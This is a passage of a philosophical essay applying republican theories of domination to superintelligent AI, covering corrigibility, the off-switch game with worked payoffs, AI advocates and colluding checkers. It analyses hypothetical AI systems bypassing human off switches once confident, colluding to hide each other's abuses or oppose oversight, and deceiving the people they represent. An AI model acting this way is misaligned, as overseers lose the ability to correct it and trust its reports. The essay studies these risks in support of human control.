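A veto used blindly would give the town influence but not control, for the same reason that a tribunal tossing a coin gives owners no control. A veto therefore suits decisions that depend largely on what people want for themselves, which they can judge without an expert. It is also of little use to patients who complain that nobody is treating them, because it can only keep things as they are. And a party that writes all the proposals can make refusal very harmful, by offering the town a choice between closing the hospital and keeping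 it open with no money. Pettit counts control of the agenda as a way of removing options, so people with a veto would also need a way to get an alternative considered.

### Who holds the switch

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into another company's computers during a test. The victim notices the attack and makes it public, but cannot switch off the agents because the developer runs them. The developer contains the agents, pauses the training of its newest models, and delays the release of one that has not reliably followed its instructions.

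In this case the developer has a practical override and is willing to use it at some commercial cost. People the systems have harmed or might harm can complain, publicise what happened or go to court, but the developer decides when to stop and when to start again. A government might be able to force a halt if the developer refused, but a voluntary pause doesn't show whether it could. Unless someone else can force a halt, everyone outside the company depends on its willingness to stop.

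## Restraint built into the stronger party

People who can't force a powerful system to stop might still be safe from it if it always stopped when they asked. Its makers could try to build it that way, so that its restraint came from its own dispositions and didn't depend on a court or army. Whether people would be free under such a system depends on the kind of restraint, because a system that won't interfere with them may still be able to.

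### Unwilling and unable

Suppose an AI system runs a town's electricity supply and never cuts anyone off to get its way. Here are four possible reasons, from the weakest restraint to the strongest:

1. It happens to be kind. It has no wish to bully the residents, and nothing would stop it if it acquired one.
2. It is firmly disposed to yield. When the council tells it to stop doing something, it stops, and only an extraordinary reason would make it refuse.
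3. It can't form the contrary wish. Nothing that happened could make it want to cut people off to get its way.
4. It can't act on the wish. The switches are in a building that only council staff can enter, or the law gives its orders no effect.

The first system is like the kind master. Pettit thinks the second is no better, because a party can act against its own principles. Lovett agrees and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that self-regulation by the powerful even reduces domination. To apply their standard, we suppose that the system changes its mind but keeps the same abilities. The lights would then go out in the second case but stay on in the fourth.

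Pettit counts only some instances of the third case. As Simpson notes, Pettit allows an internal check to count if it is disabling, as a phobia is. For example, a landlord so afraid of confrontation that he could never evict anybody has a legal power he cannot use.

Pettit accepts that, in a state of nature, parents dominate their children whether or not they care about them. It seems odd that the landlord's phobia could free his tenant when a mother's love could not free her son, since she may be as incapable of injuring him as the landlord is of evicting the tenant. The difference may be that the phobia stops the landlord whatever he believes, while the mother's restraint depends on her beliefs. She could never hurt the boy for fun, but she might lock him in his room for a year if she became convinced that this would save his soul.

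The fourth case covers two kinds of legal restraint. The first is a law that punishes the system for cutting people off, which gives it a reason to behave only if somebody can catch it and impose the penalty. Critics of Pettit complain that his theory makes every strong or persuasive person a dominator, and one reply is that a power counts as domination only if its holder could use it without risking a penalty. The reply works for a nurse, whom a court can punish for harming her patients, but not for a party that no court could punish. The second is a law that makes an order to disconnect a house void unless a council officer signs it. Nobody then has to punish the system, but the engineers who receive its orders have to check the signatures, and the system must be unable to forge them.

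### A God who cannot will evil

Some people who work on the Friendly AI problem want a guarantee that a superintelligence would never turn against us. Sparrow thinks this would require a system that wanted to serve humanity from the start and never wanted to change its motives. He admits that this case strains our ideas of free will and possibility, but he still counts it as domination, because the system could "eat" us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to do so.

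Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also thinks that fixing its motives would be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours. Finally, he questions whether a system with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent at all, and therefore whether it would be genuinely intelligent.

Luck replies that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and you are still an agent. He concedes that a system that lacks many desires might be different, so he uses God as an example. On the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account, God is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, meaning that no irrational influence affects his choices. He always knows which action is best and always does it, so he can't have immoral or irrational desires. Few people conclude that such a God would not be an agent.

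Luck seems right about agency. Pettit counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal as circumstances vary, even if it could not have had other goals. Sparrow's doubt would not help his argument much anyway, because if the hardwired system were not an agent, it could not dominate anyone.

But the comparison with God doesn't show that hardwired goodness would leave people free, and Luck doesn't claim it does. He quotes Pettit's view that someone dominates you if he acts on his own interpretation of your interests and discounts yours. A God who can't will evil could still flood the world if that were for the best. Likewise, a superintelligence that could not want anything it thought bad for a town could still close the town's hospital over everyone's objections. Like the mother, it would be limited only by its own judgement. The residents need it to be unable to carry on once they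 have successfully challenged it.

Luck also points out that in 1997 Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republican regime. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. Pettit was asking who could maintain the institutions that check power. Incorruptible machines might do that well, but citizens would still need a check on the machines.

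### Rules instead of control

Lovett's theory of arbitrary power offers a way to avoid domination without giving control to the people affected. In his earlier work, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats his example of a society where one group has unchecked power over the others. The weaker groups can't challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. He was even willing to say that apartheid might have stopped being domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, although it would still have been oppressive.

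If Lovett is right, a superintelligence that reliably kept to published rules might not dominate people who had no say in those rules and could not follow its reasoning. They would only need to recognise a breach, as a chess player recognises an illegal move. Pettit requires more, because he thinks the people subject to a power must share in controlling it.

Rules help even people who had no part in making them. Suppose a new law lets a man put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids him to whip her. She is better off, as Lovett's view implies, because he no longer decides alone what he may do to her. But if his group can change the law and hers can't, she is still exposed to whatever his group decides, and Pettit's view explains why that gives her a complaint.

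Lovett's example also depends on somebody making the powerful group obey the judges. With a superior agent, it is hard to say who that would be. If people could do it themselves, they would already have an external check. If the system enforced the rules on itself, the rules would be no more secure than its disposition to follow them. Another system of equal ability might enforce them, if people had one they could rely on.

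Enforcers must also interpret the rules. A rule against cutting off anyone's electricity except in an emergency requires somebody to decide what counts as an emergency, and the system would usually be the best judge of that. Simple prohibitions with no exceptions would leave it less discretion, but would sometimes stop it from doing what everyone wanted.

### Four routes to corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction or shutdown even where it could resist. Rost calls this both the most important of his requirements and the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. He considers four ways this might come about:

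- **The system values accepting limits.** Rost objects that this only restates the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the values people want it to have.
- **Its architecture makes it impossible to get round the limits, however capable it is.** Researchers are working on this, but nobody has demonstrated a solution for a system that capable.
- **It lacks the capability to get round them.** Rost thinks this contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people.
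- **It concludes for itself that it should accept correction**, because government works better when people trust it. Rost is unsure whether this differs from the first route, but he doesn't want to rule it out.

His objection to the third route is too quick. He defines his imagined authority by its cognitive capabilities, but a system could be far better than anyone at managing electricity without having access to the building where the switches are. The contradiction arises only if superior intelligence can always get around a physical barrier, an assumption Sparrow called an article of faith.

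The second and third routes would make the system unable to resist correction, while the first and fourth would make it unwilling to. By Pettit's standard, the first and fourth would therefore not end domination even if they worked perfectly, unless the system's values left it unable to resist, as a phobia can leave a person unable to act. The fourth also looks fragile, because a system that accepts correction to keep people's trust has less reason to accept it once it can govern without that trust, which might happen when people can no longer manage without the system.

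### The off-switch game

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would allow a shutdown, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

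Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a machine whose goal is to satisfy its human user's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence the machine is about to do something she would not like. In their game, the machine moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and being switched off is worth 0. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the action is good, and let *e* be the chance that she decides wrongly, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is

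10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If it defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the expected value is

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

If a machine is 60 per cent sure that an action is good, its expected payoff is 2 from acting alone and 6 − 10*e* from deferring to a person whose error rate is *e*, so it defers if *e* is below 40 per cent. More generally, if the machine's probability *p* that the action is good is above one half, it defers if *e* < 1 − *p*.

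| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.1% |

The limit in the last column is the machine's own chance of being wrong, so the machine defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

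Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it has any doubt about whether the action is good. If it has no doubt, it is willing to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and he would be a very poor judge of whether to stop it.

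Their full model lets the action have any value, and makes mistakes likelier when less is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions aren't random. The second is what it would expect to lose if its switch were triggered at random. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the model to two probabilities, much as the worked case does: the machine's belief that the action is the better choice and the chance that the human acts rationally.

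### Why deference fades as the gap grows

As a machine becomes more capable, it will often be more certain of its conclusions, and the people checking it will find its decisions harder to judge. In the game, these changes raise *p* and *e*, and both increases reduce the machine's reason to defer.

If the tribunal judged 70 per cent of the building manager's decisions correctly, a manager playing the off-switch game would defer to it when 60 per cent sure that a repair was good, but not when 80 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, it would expect the owners to get a payoff of 9 if it bypassed the tribunal and only 6.5 if it obeyed. The manager still wants only what is good for the owners, but it stops deferring because it has become a better judge of that than they are. On these assumptions, a machine's concern for people gives it a reason to obey them only while the gap in ability is modest.

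People may continue to know better than a machine what they want. A machine that was unsure about the retired teacher's priorities would have reason to ask her, even if it knew far more about buildings. She might lose this advantage if the machine could learn her preferences by observing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide.

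Designers could deliberately keep the machine uncertain so that it defers. If they made a manager that was right 95 per cent of the time behave as if it were only 60 per cent sure, it would defer to the tribunal, but the owners would lose an expected 2.5 on every such decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that forcing it to defer loses more value when it has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a machine that is too certain resists an irrational human and one that is too uncertain defers too readily to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human has limited rationality, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain.

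Even a perfectly rational human may not get to decide if the machine knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a machine has code for deleting some of its user's files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

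| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to say yes only if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint policy sometimes has the machine act without asking her, even though she never makes a mistake and they both have the same payoffs.

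Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, or can tell it everything she knows, the machine can do as well as possible without ever deferring to her. This weakens the hope that a friendly superintelligence would keep people in charge by consulting them, because the more it learned of what they knew, the less reason it would have to let them decide. In some cases, informing people better or telling the machine less makes it defer less, so designers can't safely assume that either change will make it defer more.

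All these results depend on strong assumptions. In the version that Garber and colleagues analyse, the human and the machine share the same payoff, asking does not lower that payoff, they play a single round, and both know the rules of the game. A machine that is confident in a mistaken view of what people want may bypass them and do harm.

The game also has only one human, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could represent all of humanity. Contestation is often a dispute between a few people and everyone else. An action worth +10 to a region may close a clinic and leave its 2,000 patients much worse off, and a machine that deferred to the region as a whole would give those patients no say of their own.

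From a republican point of view, the more basic problem is that the machine decides whether people are reliable enough to obey. Pettit requires control that doesn't depend on the powerful party's willingness to cooperate, but in this game people's control always depends on the machine's willingness.

### Obedience that ignores the odds

A machine might instead defer to people regardless of what it thinks of their judgement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent that ranks its values in strict order, so that no amount of a lower value can make up for any loss of a higher one. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach and telling them the truth all rank above its task. Built this way, the building manager would obey the tribunal even when it was 95 per cent sure the tribunal was wrong.

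The paper proves that an agent with these values would be corrigible in a single decision, however imperfectly rational the human was. It also shows that neither corrigibility nor benefit guarantees the other. In the worked case, if the machine is 60 per cent sure and the human is wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worse on average than having no machine, yet a corrigible machine still defers. Republicans have reason to accept some of this loss, since people who can be overruled whenever they are mistaken have no control.

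An agent that was truthful and stopped when people told it to would solve much of the problem of enforcement. But it would not tell people when they ought to stop it, and those who could not follow its true explanations would still be guessing, so they would be unable to use their override well.

### Who can rewrite the restraint

Suppose a hypnotist gives a slave's master a horror of violence that he can't overcome. The hypnotist can remove it with a word, and can just as easily give the master a craving to hurt the slave. The horror disables the master, so by Pettit's test he can't interfere at will. But the slave is safe only as long as the hypnotist wants her to be.

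An AI system's ranking of values raises the same difficulty. If the system can rewrite the ranking, people are protected only by its unwillingness to do so. If the company that built the system can rewrite the ranking overnight, they depend on the company. If nobody can rewrite it, nobody can use it against them, but they can't correct it either, and Sparrow's worry about a fixed and mistaken idea of their interests applies again.

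People would be better placed if changing the ranking required a public procedure in which they shared control and could challenge a proposed change before it took effect. The system would then resemble the friend who keeps your passport on terms you set. But the procedure would have to bind the engineers who could bypass it, because whoever can redesign an agent's dispositions holds the power those dispositions restrain.

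## Contesting through representatives and rival powers

People who can't check a power themselves may still be safe from it if someone else checks it for them. Small children can't take their parents to court and future generations can't vote today, but social workers, judges and campaigners sometimes act for them. Republican theorists disagree about whether such help removes domination or only reduces it. People living under an authority far more capable than they are might also need someone to object on their behalf.

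### Children and the adults around them

*Republican Children* (Brooks 2024) collects Pettit's few remarks on children. In 1997 Pettit wrote that children are in a "special position", because adults have to discipline and educate them if they are to be free later. He wanted children to have as much protection against arbitrary power as anyone else, and thought parents and teachers could interfere a good deal as long as their interference tracked the children's interests. But he later said that his conception of the citizenry excludes children, which is awkward for a theory that requires equal liberty.

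In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2021) argues that neither Pettit's test of control nor Lovett's test of public rules is suitable for judging whether power over children is arbitrary, because children lack the moral authority to control the adults looking after them or to decide on the rules. She therefore returns to Pettit's older idea that power must track the interests of those under it. On this view, an adult dominates a child to the extent that he could set back the child's interests with impunity. These interests include food, safety, affection, becoming autonomous, and making the choices for which the child is already mature enough.

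By this standard, ordinary parents dominate their children in two ways. First, nearly anyone who has a child may raise it, and they lose that right only for proven abuse or neglect, even if somebody else would do it much better. Second, parents have powers that serve no interest of the child's. In many places they can refuse a vaccination, dismiss a nanny whom the child loves, or end the child's friendships by moving house. Gheaus objects most to their power to keep other adults out of the child's life, which gives them a monopoly of care.

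Gheaus wants every child to have lasting relationships with several adults, who could not exclude one another except for the child's sake. She suggests compulsory, well-staffed day care and secular godparents with a duty to provide alternative care. A teenager who had fallen out badly with her parents could then stay with her godparent for a while, and her parents could not forbid it. Adults who saw a child regularly would also be more likely to notice if one of the others was hurting her. Gheaus compares this to dividing the power of a state among agents with "structural incentives to remain independent from each other". She rejects John Ferejohn's suggestion that republicans should rely on parents' virtue, because republicans don't rely on anyone else's.

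The teenager can protect herself without winning an argument with her parents, as long as she knows that she is unhappy and where else she can go. A baby can't do this, so its safety depends entirely on whether other adults notice and care.

Gheaus thinks these reforms would reduce domination without removing it. Children need intimacy, and a family would have little if inspectors reviewed every decision. Parents must therefore keep some power they could abuse without being caught, which she finds regrettable but worth accepting. In a blog post, *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus points out that a kind slave-owner can free his slaves, but a parent who handed her child over to the state would hardly serve the child's interests.

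Brooks thinks republicans can say that domination disappears altogether. A police officer has some discretion about whom to search, but on this view she doesn't dominate anyone if citizens control the rules that limit her. Likewise, parents may decide whether to raise a child as a vegetarian or in a religion, but they may not starve the child. If citizens set these limits through public argument, parents who respect those limits have legitimate authority over their children and do not dominate them.

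Children, as a class, take no part in this argument, which Brooks admits is a serious objection. He replies that nobody has to take part in every public decision, and that children are excluded only temporarily, since they will grow up and help set the limits for the next generation.

The comparison with the police seems to fail because a man who resents being searched belongs to the public that controls the police, while a six-year-old doesn't belong to any public that controls adults. Brooks's argument shows at most that individual parents don't dominate their children. Adults collectively have a power over children that the children can't check, and growing up gives people a say only in other people's childhoods. Gheaus's more modest verdict is therefore more plausible. Brooks's second reply would also fail under a permanent asymmetry, because people under a superintelligence would be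 like children who never grew up.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

When an adult has a severe cognitive disability or dementia, the law often lets somebody else make decisions for her. In *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, O'Shea (2017) argues that such laws create arbitrary power, which can make people servile and insecure. A patient whose doctors might declare her incapable has a reason to keep them happy. O'Shea criticises legal tests that are "diagnostic" instead of "functional". A functional test depends on whether a person can do what the decision requires, such as understanding and comparing her options. Someone with schizophrenia might pass it but fail a diagnostic test, which depends on what condition she has.

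One of his two remedies is to let people authorise later decisions in advance. A woman in the early stages of dementia might choose who will act for her and write down which treatments she would refuse. She is then much like the drinker who gave away the key to his alcohol cabinet on his own terms. This doesn't help anyone who has never been able to make such a plan. Baccarini and Šušnjar, in *Democracy, Ageing, Disability*, discuss severe cognitive disability and severe decline in old age together because they think the two raise analogous problems of justice, but the two conditions differ in whether people had an earlier chance to plan.

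O'Shea's other remedy is to give people with psychological disabilities more control over the design and administration of capacity laws. He had already argued in *Disability and Domination* (2015) that contestatory democracy has limits for people with cognitive disabilities and that a participatory alternative would serve them better. Someone who has been through compulsory treatment may know things about it that no official does, and can use that knowledge on behalf of others who can't describe their own treatment.

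Another approach is to help a person decide instead of deciding for her. A friend might explain to a woman with an intellectual disability what moving to a new flat would involve, and help her tell the housing office what she wants. This respects her judgement more than a guardian's decision would. But the friend chooses what to explain and in what order, so he could steer her without her noticing. She is safer if other people sometimes see her without him.

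O'Shea presents his remedies as ways to secure freedom, and they could do so for people who can plan ahead or take part in public decisions. For someone who can do neither, they seem able only to reduce domination, because other people still have to interpret what she wants and she cannot correct them.

### Animals and people not yet born

Luck quotes Pettit's example of a bridled horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins whenever he wants. Pettit uses the example to explain human freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether non-domination is an ideal for animals. Andreas Schmidt argued in *Persons or Property* (2018) that it isn't, although animals can gain or lose freedom in the ordinary liberal sense of having options. On his view, a horse loses some freedom when it is shut in a stall all day, but not merely because somebody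 owns it.

Vets, inspectors and charities can object on an animal's behalf because a vet can see that a horse is starving, whatever the owner says, and a court can then fine the owner or take the horse away. Yet in England an owner may have a healthy animal painlessly killed, and no charity can stop him. If animals can be dominated, welfare laws reduce that domination by forbidding some uses of the owner's power, but he remains free to use it in other ways.

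Future people can't complain or show signs of harm. John Nolt argued in *Greenhouse Gas Emission and the Domination of Posterity* (2011) that our emissions nevertheless dominate them, and Patrick Taylor Smith defended a similar view of relations between generations in *The Intergenerational Storm* (2013). If domination counted only once its victims existed, complaints about it would always come too late, because the decisions that limited their options would already have been made. This is a reply to the possible objection that nobody can dominate people who don't exist.

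Some countries have appointed an official to speak for future people. The commissioner for future generations in Wales can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't veto their decisions. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006. Nobody replaced him when his term ended, and the future people he represented could not object.

On Nolt's and Smith's arguments, present people can reduce their domination of posterity by emitting less and by binding themselves to rules that are hard to change. But they can't eliminate that domination, because they have to enforce the rules themselves and could repeal them.

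### Colonial guardianship

Powerful people have often claimed to act for others who could have spoken for themselves. Brooks quotes John Stuart Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that his defence of liberty was not meant to cover children. Mill also excluded societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", treating a whole people as legally under age. He worked for most of his life for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

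The League of Nations put the same idea into international law after the First World War. Its covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of more advanced nations, because their peoples were supposedly not yet able to stand by themselves. The inhabitants could petition a commission in Geneva, but had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about, and the commission could only advise. South Africa received its mandate over what is now Namibia in 1920 and didn't leave until 1990.

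This arrangement had a guardian, a ward and a body to hear complaints, much as guardianship law for children does. But the ward's incapacity was invented, and the guardian profited from the ward's land and labour. O'Shea's *Civic Republican Disability Justice* lists the power of colonial states over colonists and of masters over slaves among the classic republican examples of domination.

His objection to diagnostic tests helps explain what went wrong. Colonial governments in effect applied such a test to entire populations, judging people by their group rather than by what they could do. A functional test would have examined whether particular people could make particular decisions, and many would have passed at once. It also matters who applies the test, since a government that profits from finding people incapable will tend to find them so.

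Guardians can also create the incapacity they claim to have found. Until 1922 Indians had to sit the senior civil service's entrance examination in London, which kept most of them out of posts where they could have gained experience of governing. This would fail Gheaus's standard for parents even if the inexperience had been real, because she requires parents to help their children become autonomous and to let their children's freedom of choice grow.

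A superintelligence's advantage over people might be real. Robert Dahl's best-known objection to rule by superior guardians is that no group has ever had the knowledge and virtue it would need, and Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge. But someone would still have to decide which decisions were beyond people's abilities, and the system or the company that owned it would gain from classifying many decisions that way. Colonial history suggests that people should insist on a separate test for each kind of decision, repeated regularly and conducted by someone with nothing to gain from the result.

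### Why representatives need to be peers

A father tells a social worker that his daughter got her bruises by falling downstairs. The social worker can judge his story because she has seen falls and heard excuses before, and because he isn't much better at inventing stories than she is at seeing through them. If she isn't sure, she can ask a doctor. The girl may be only two, but the social worker acting for her is about as capable as the father she needs protection from.

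The same is true of the other representatives. A vet knows at least as much about lameness as a horse's owner, and a commissioner for future generations can follow a minister's budget. They all meet what might be called the peer condition. Someone who objects for others must be able, alone or with whatever help she can get, to judge the powerful party's conduct in the matter under dispute, but she needn't be its equal in anything else.

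Rost observes that when philosophers extended Rawls's theory and republicanism to international justice and obligations between generations, they kept the assumption that the parties have comparable cognitive abilities. Future people are separated from us by time, not by any great difference in ability. Children and people with severe disabilities are much less able than those who have power over them, but their representatives aren't. These cases therefore give some support to the hope that people can be safe under a power they can't judge for themselves, but not to the hope that they would be safe if nobody else could judge it either.

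Human representatives have two further advantages. They were all children once and may have dementia one day, so they have some idea of what the people they act for need. They also have the support of a society much stronger than any parent, so a social worker who is frightened of a violent father can return with the police.

No human could meet the peer condition in a dispute with a superintelligence that had a radical advantage, so the representative would have to be another AI system. People could divide the work of government among several systems that check one another, or give citizens an advocate that takes no part in governing and brings complaints for them, as a lawyer does.

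Rost assumes a single authority for simplicity. He allows that several superintelligent systems with different goals would change his analysis, especially of resilience and non-domination, and thinks this case may deserve separate treatment. He also sees a tension between having many independent centres of power and having one higher tier of government. He doesn't say how the systems would check one another or what ordinary people would do meanwhile.

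The treaty case shows how an advocate might help. Suppose the country accused of hiding a laboratory hires a second system, built by a different company, to examine the same records. The second system reports that the pattern behind the accusation comes from a soap factory that changed its supplier in March. The governments now have an explanation they can check, because inspectors can visit the factory and look at its invoices.

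The second system might instead reply with another pattern that nobody can see. The governments would then have two reports they couldn't follow. They would at least know that the systems disagreed, and they might refuse to impose sanctions until the systems agreed, but they wouldn't know which was right. An advocate therefore helps people most when it finds a mistake they can confirm for themselves.

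### The advocate as a new master

Suppose the retired teacher gets an AI advocate to fight the bill for her new roof. To have a chance against the building's manager, the advocate has to be about as good as the manager at understanding buildings and arguing about them. If it tells her to pay, she can't tell whether it has examined the case properly, given up too soon or made a deal with the manager. It could also mislead her about her options. She has gained some protection from the manager by becoming dependent on an advocate that outmatches her just as much.

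The law has long faced a milder version of this problem with trustees and lawyers. Evan Fox-Decent and other philosophers hold that the state is a fiduciary, a party whose authority comes from a duty to act in another's interests. Rost thinks this theory leaves the most room for limited government by AI, since people don't have to choose their fiduciary or be its equals. He also thinks the capability gap undermines this theory most, because the theory requires that people can judge the fiduciary's performance and end the arrangement.

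One remedy is to limit what the advocate can do. It might have the right to read the manager's records and bring a case before the tribunal, but not to settle the case, spend money or give orders. It then couldn't replace anyone's roof, but it could still deceive its client, so the limits would remove only some of its power over her.

Gheaus's proposal for children suggests another. The teacher could have several advocates, none of which could stop her from consulting the others. If the first told her that she had no case, she could ask a second without the first knowing. An advocate could then safely mislead her only if the others went along with it. Gheaus also points out that licensing extra carers would be easier than licensing parents, because the state would only have to find adults who were unlikely to harm children, not the best possible carers. People might likewise manage with several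 adequate advocates instead of one perfect one, although it is harder to judge whether an AI system is likely to harm someone than whether a neighbour is.

Being able to change advocates would also give people some power, even if they understood little. Brooks discusses Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's claim that liberals see exit as the main cure for domination, while republicans prefer voice. In their example, the best protection for a badly treated employee is a competitive labour market in which he can find another job. Someone who felt that her advocate wasn't listening could similarly switch to another. But she might leave an honest advocate that gave her bad news for a dishonest one that flattered her. And changing advocates wouldn't let anyone escape the authority's decisions, since a town can't have a separate hospital policy for each resident.

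### Checkers that collude

Several advocates are better than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of a manager's next 1,000 decisions are bad, and each advocate has an 80 per cent chance of objecting to each bad decision and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to each good one.

| Arrangement | Bad decisions challenged (of 10) | Good decisions challenged (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
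| One advocate | 8 | About 50 |
| Five independent advocates, any of which can bring a challenge | Almost 10 | About 224 |
| Five independent advocates, two of which must agree | About 9.9 | About 22 |
| Five copies of one advocate, under either rule | 8 | About 50 |

The third arrangement does better than a single advocate on both counts. Residents who know nothing about roofs could still require two advocates to agree. But under that rule, a resident with an unusual complaint would get no hearing if only one advocate saw its merit.

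If one company made all five systems from the same model, though, the residents would get the results in the last row while believing they had those in the third row. They could partly guard against this by planting mistakes in the records and checking whether the advocates missed the same ones. They could also hire advocates from rival companies, but rivals may train their systems on much the same material.

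Systems that reach different conclusions might still agree to hide them. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had cooperated with one another, so nominally separating systems does not guarantee that they will act independently. The debate experiments assumed that the two sides opposed each other, which a proposal for government can't simply assume.

People might give the systems a reason to expose one another by rewarding exposure and regularly replacing one of them. Suppose each of two systems gains one unit of value for every year that both keep quiet about each other's abuses, and people offer five units to a system that exposes the other. Silence is worth more if the two expect to work together for more than five years, but replacing one of them every three years would limit the gain from silence to three units, so exposure would be worth more. Auditing rules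 sometimes require a change of auditor for a similar reason.

Rewarding systems for reporting abuses would work only if people knew what the systems wanted, could provide it and could tell true accusations from false ones, since a system might invent an abuse to collect the reward. A system due for replacement might also make a deal with its successor, if it could communicate with the successor or predict how the successor would reason.

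Rivals can still share an interest. Oil companies compete for customers but lobby together against a tax on oil. AI systems with different goals might likewise disagree about everything else but all oppose human oversight, because it limits all of them. They would then reliably check any system that threatened the others, but would be much less reliable when a system threatened people.

### Bystanders to a balance of power

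Even systems that never colluded might leave people with no part in governing themselves. In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), Schmidt argued that two people can dominate each other even when neither has an advantage. His main example is gun ownership. If two neighbours both carry guns, each can kill the other, and being equally dangerous doesn't make either of them secure. He argues that this gives republicans a reason to support gun control.

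Pettit had a similar reservation about reciprocal power. Two superintelligences that could each destroy the other might be in the same position as the neighbours, if each could interfere with the other's choices. But the people living under them would be worse off than either, because they would be exposed to both superintelligences without being able to threaten them in return.

Schmidt's argument also counts against giving every citizen a powerful AI system for self-defence. If each system could cut off a neighbour's electricity or empty his bank account, citizens could defend themselves against the authority only by becoming a threat to one another. They would be better off with advocates that could only bring complaints, provided that some institution enforced the findings. This arrangement is a form of Pettit's constitutional provision and also needs a strong enforcer.

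Weak countries have sometimes lived between great powers that checked one another. In 1839 five European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain got both to promise again to respect it, and both kept the promise. The rivalry protected Belgium until Germany invaded in 1914. Russia, Prussia and Austria, by contrast, had kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland in 1772, 1793 and 1795, until none of it was left.

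Belgium's safety depended largely on other countries' interests, which could change without anything changing in Belgium. People protected by a balance between AI systems would be in a similar position. Suppose system A wants to close a town's hospital and system B would stop it. By the test Kolodny proposed for republicans, A alone doesn't dominate the town, because it would fail if it tried. But the residents are safe only as long as B keeps objecting, just as the slave with three masters is safe only until two of them agree. If the systems made a deal in which A closed the hospital and B got a power station, the residents could do nothing to prevent it.

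Republicans could still prefer this balance to a single superintelligence. A needs B's consent, so it can no longer act at will, and on Pettit's view domination is less severe when interference is harder. The balance reduces domination, as having several carers does for a small child, but it doesn't give the town control over either system.

### From protection to control

We can test whether the residents have control by asking what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Suppose they object to closing the hospital, and it stays open. Their objection made a difference if the hospital would have closed had they preferred a larger one twenty miles away and said so. If it would have stayed open anyway, because system B rated that outcome best for them, they were protected but had no control over the decision.

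An arrangement of AI advocates could pass this test if it met the following conditions:

1. Any resident can start a challenge, and the advocate can't refuse to bring it or drop it without her agreement.
2. The advocate argues for what she says she wants. It may tell her that she is mistaken, but it may not pursue its own idea of her interests instead.
3. People can dismiss an advocate and choose another without needing help from any of the systems.
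4. The advocates are independent enough that they seldom miss the same mistakes, and people can test whether they are.
5. A successful challenge stops the decision even if every system would rather go ahead.

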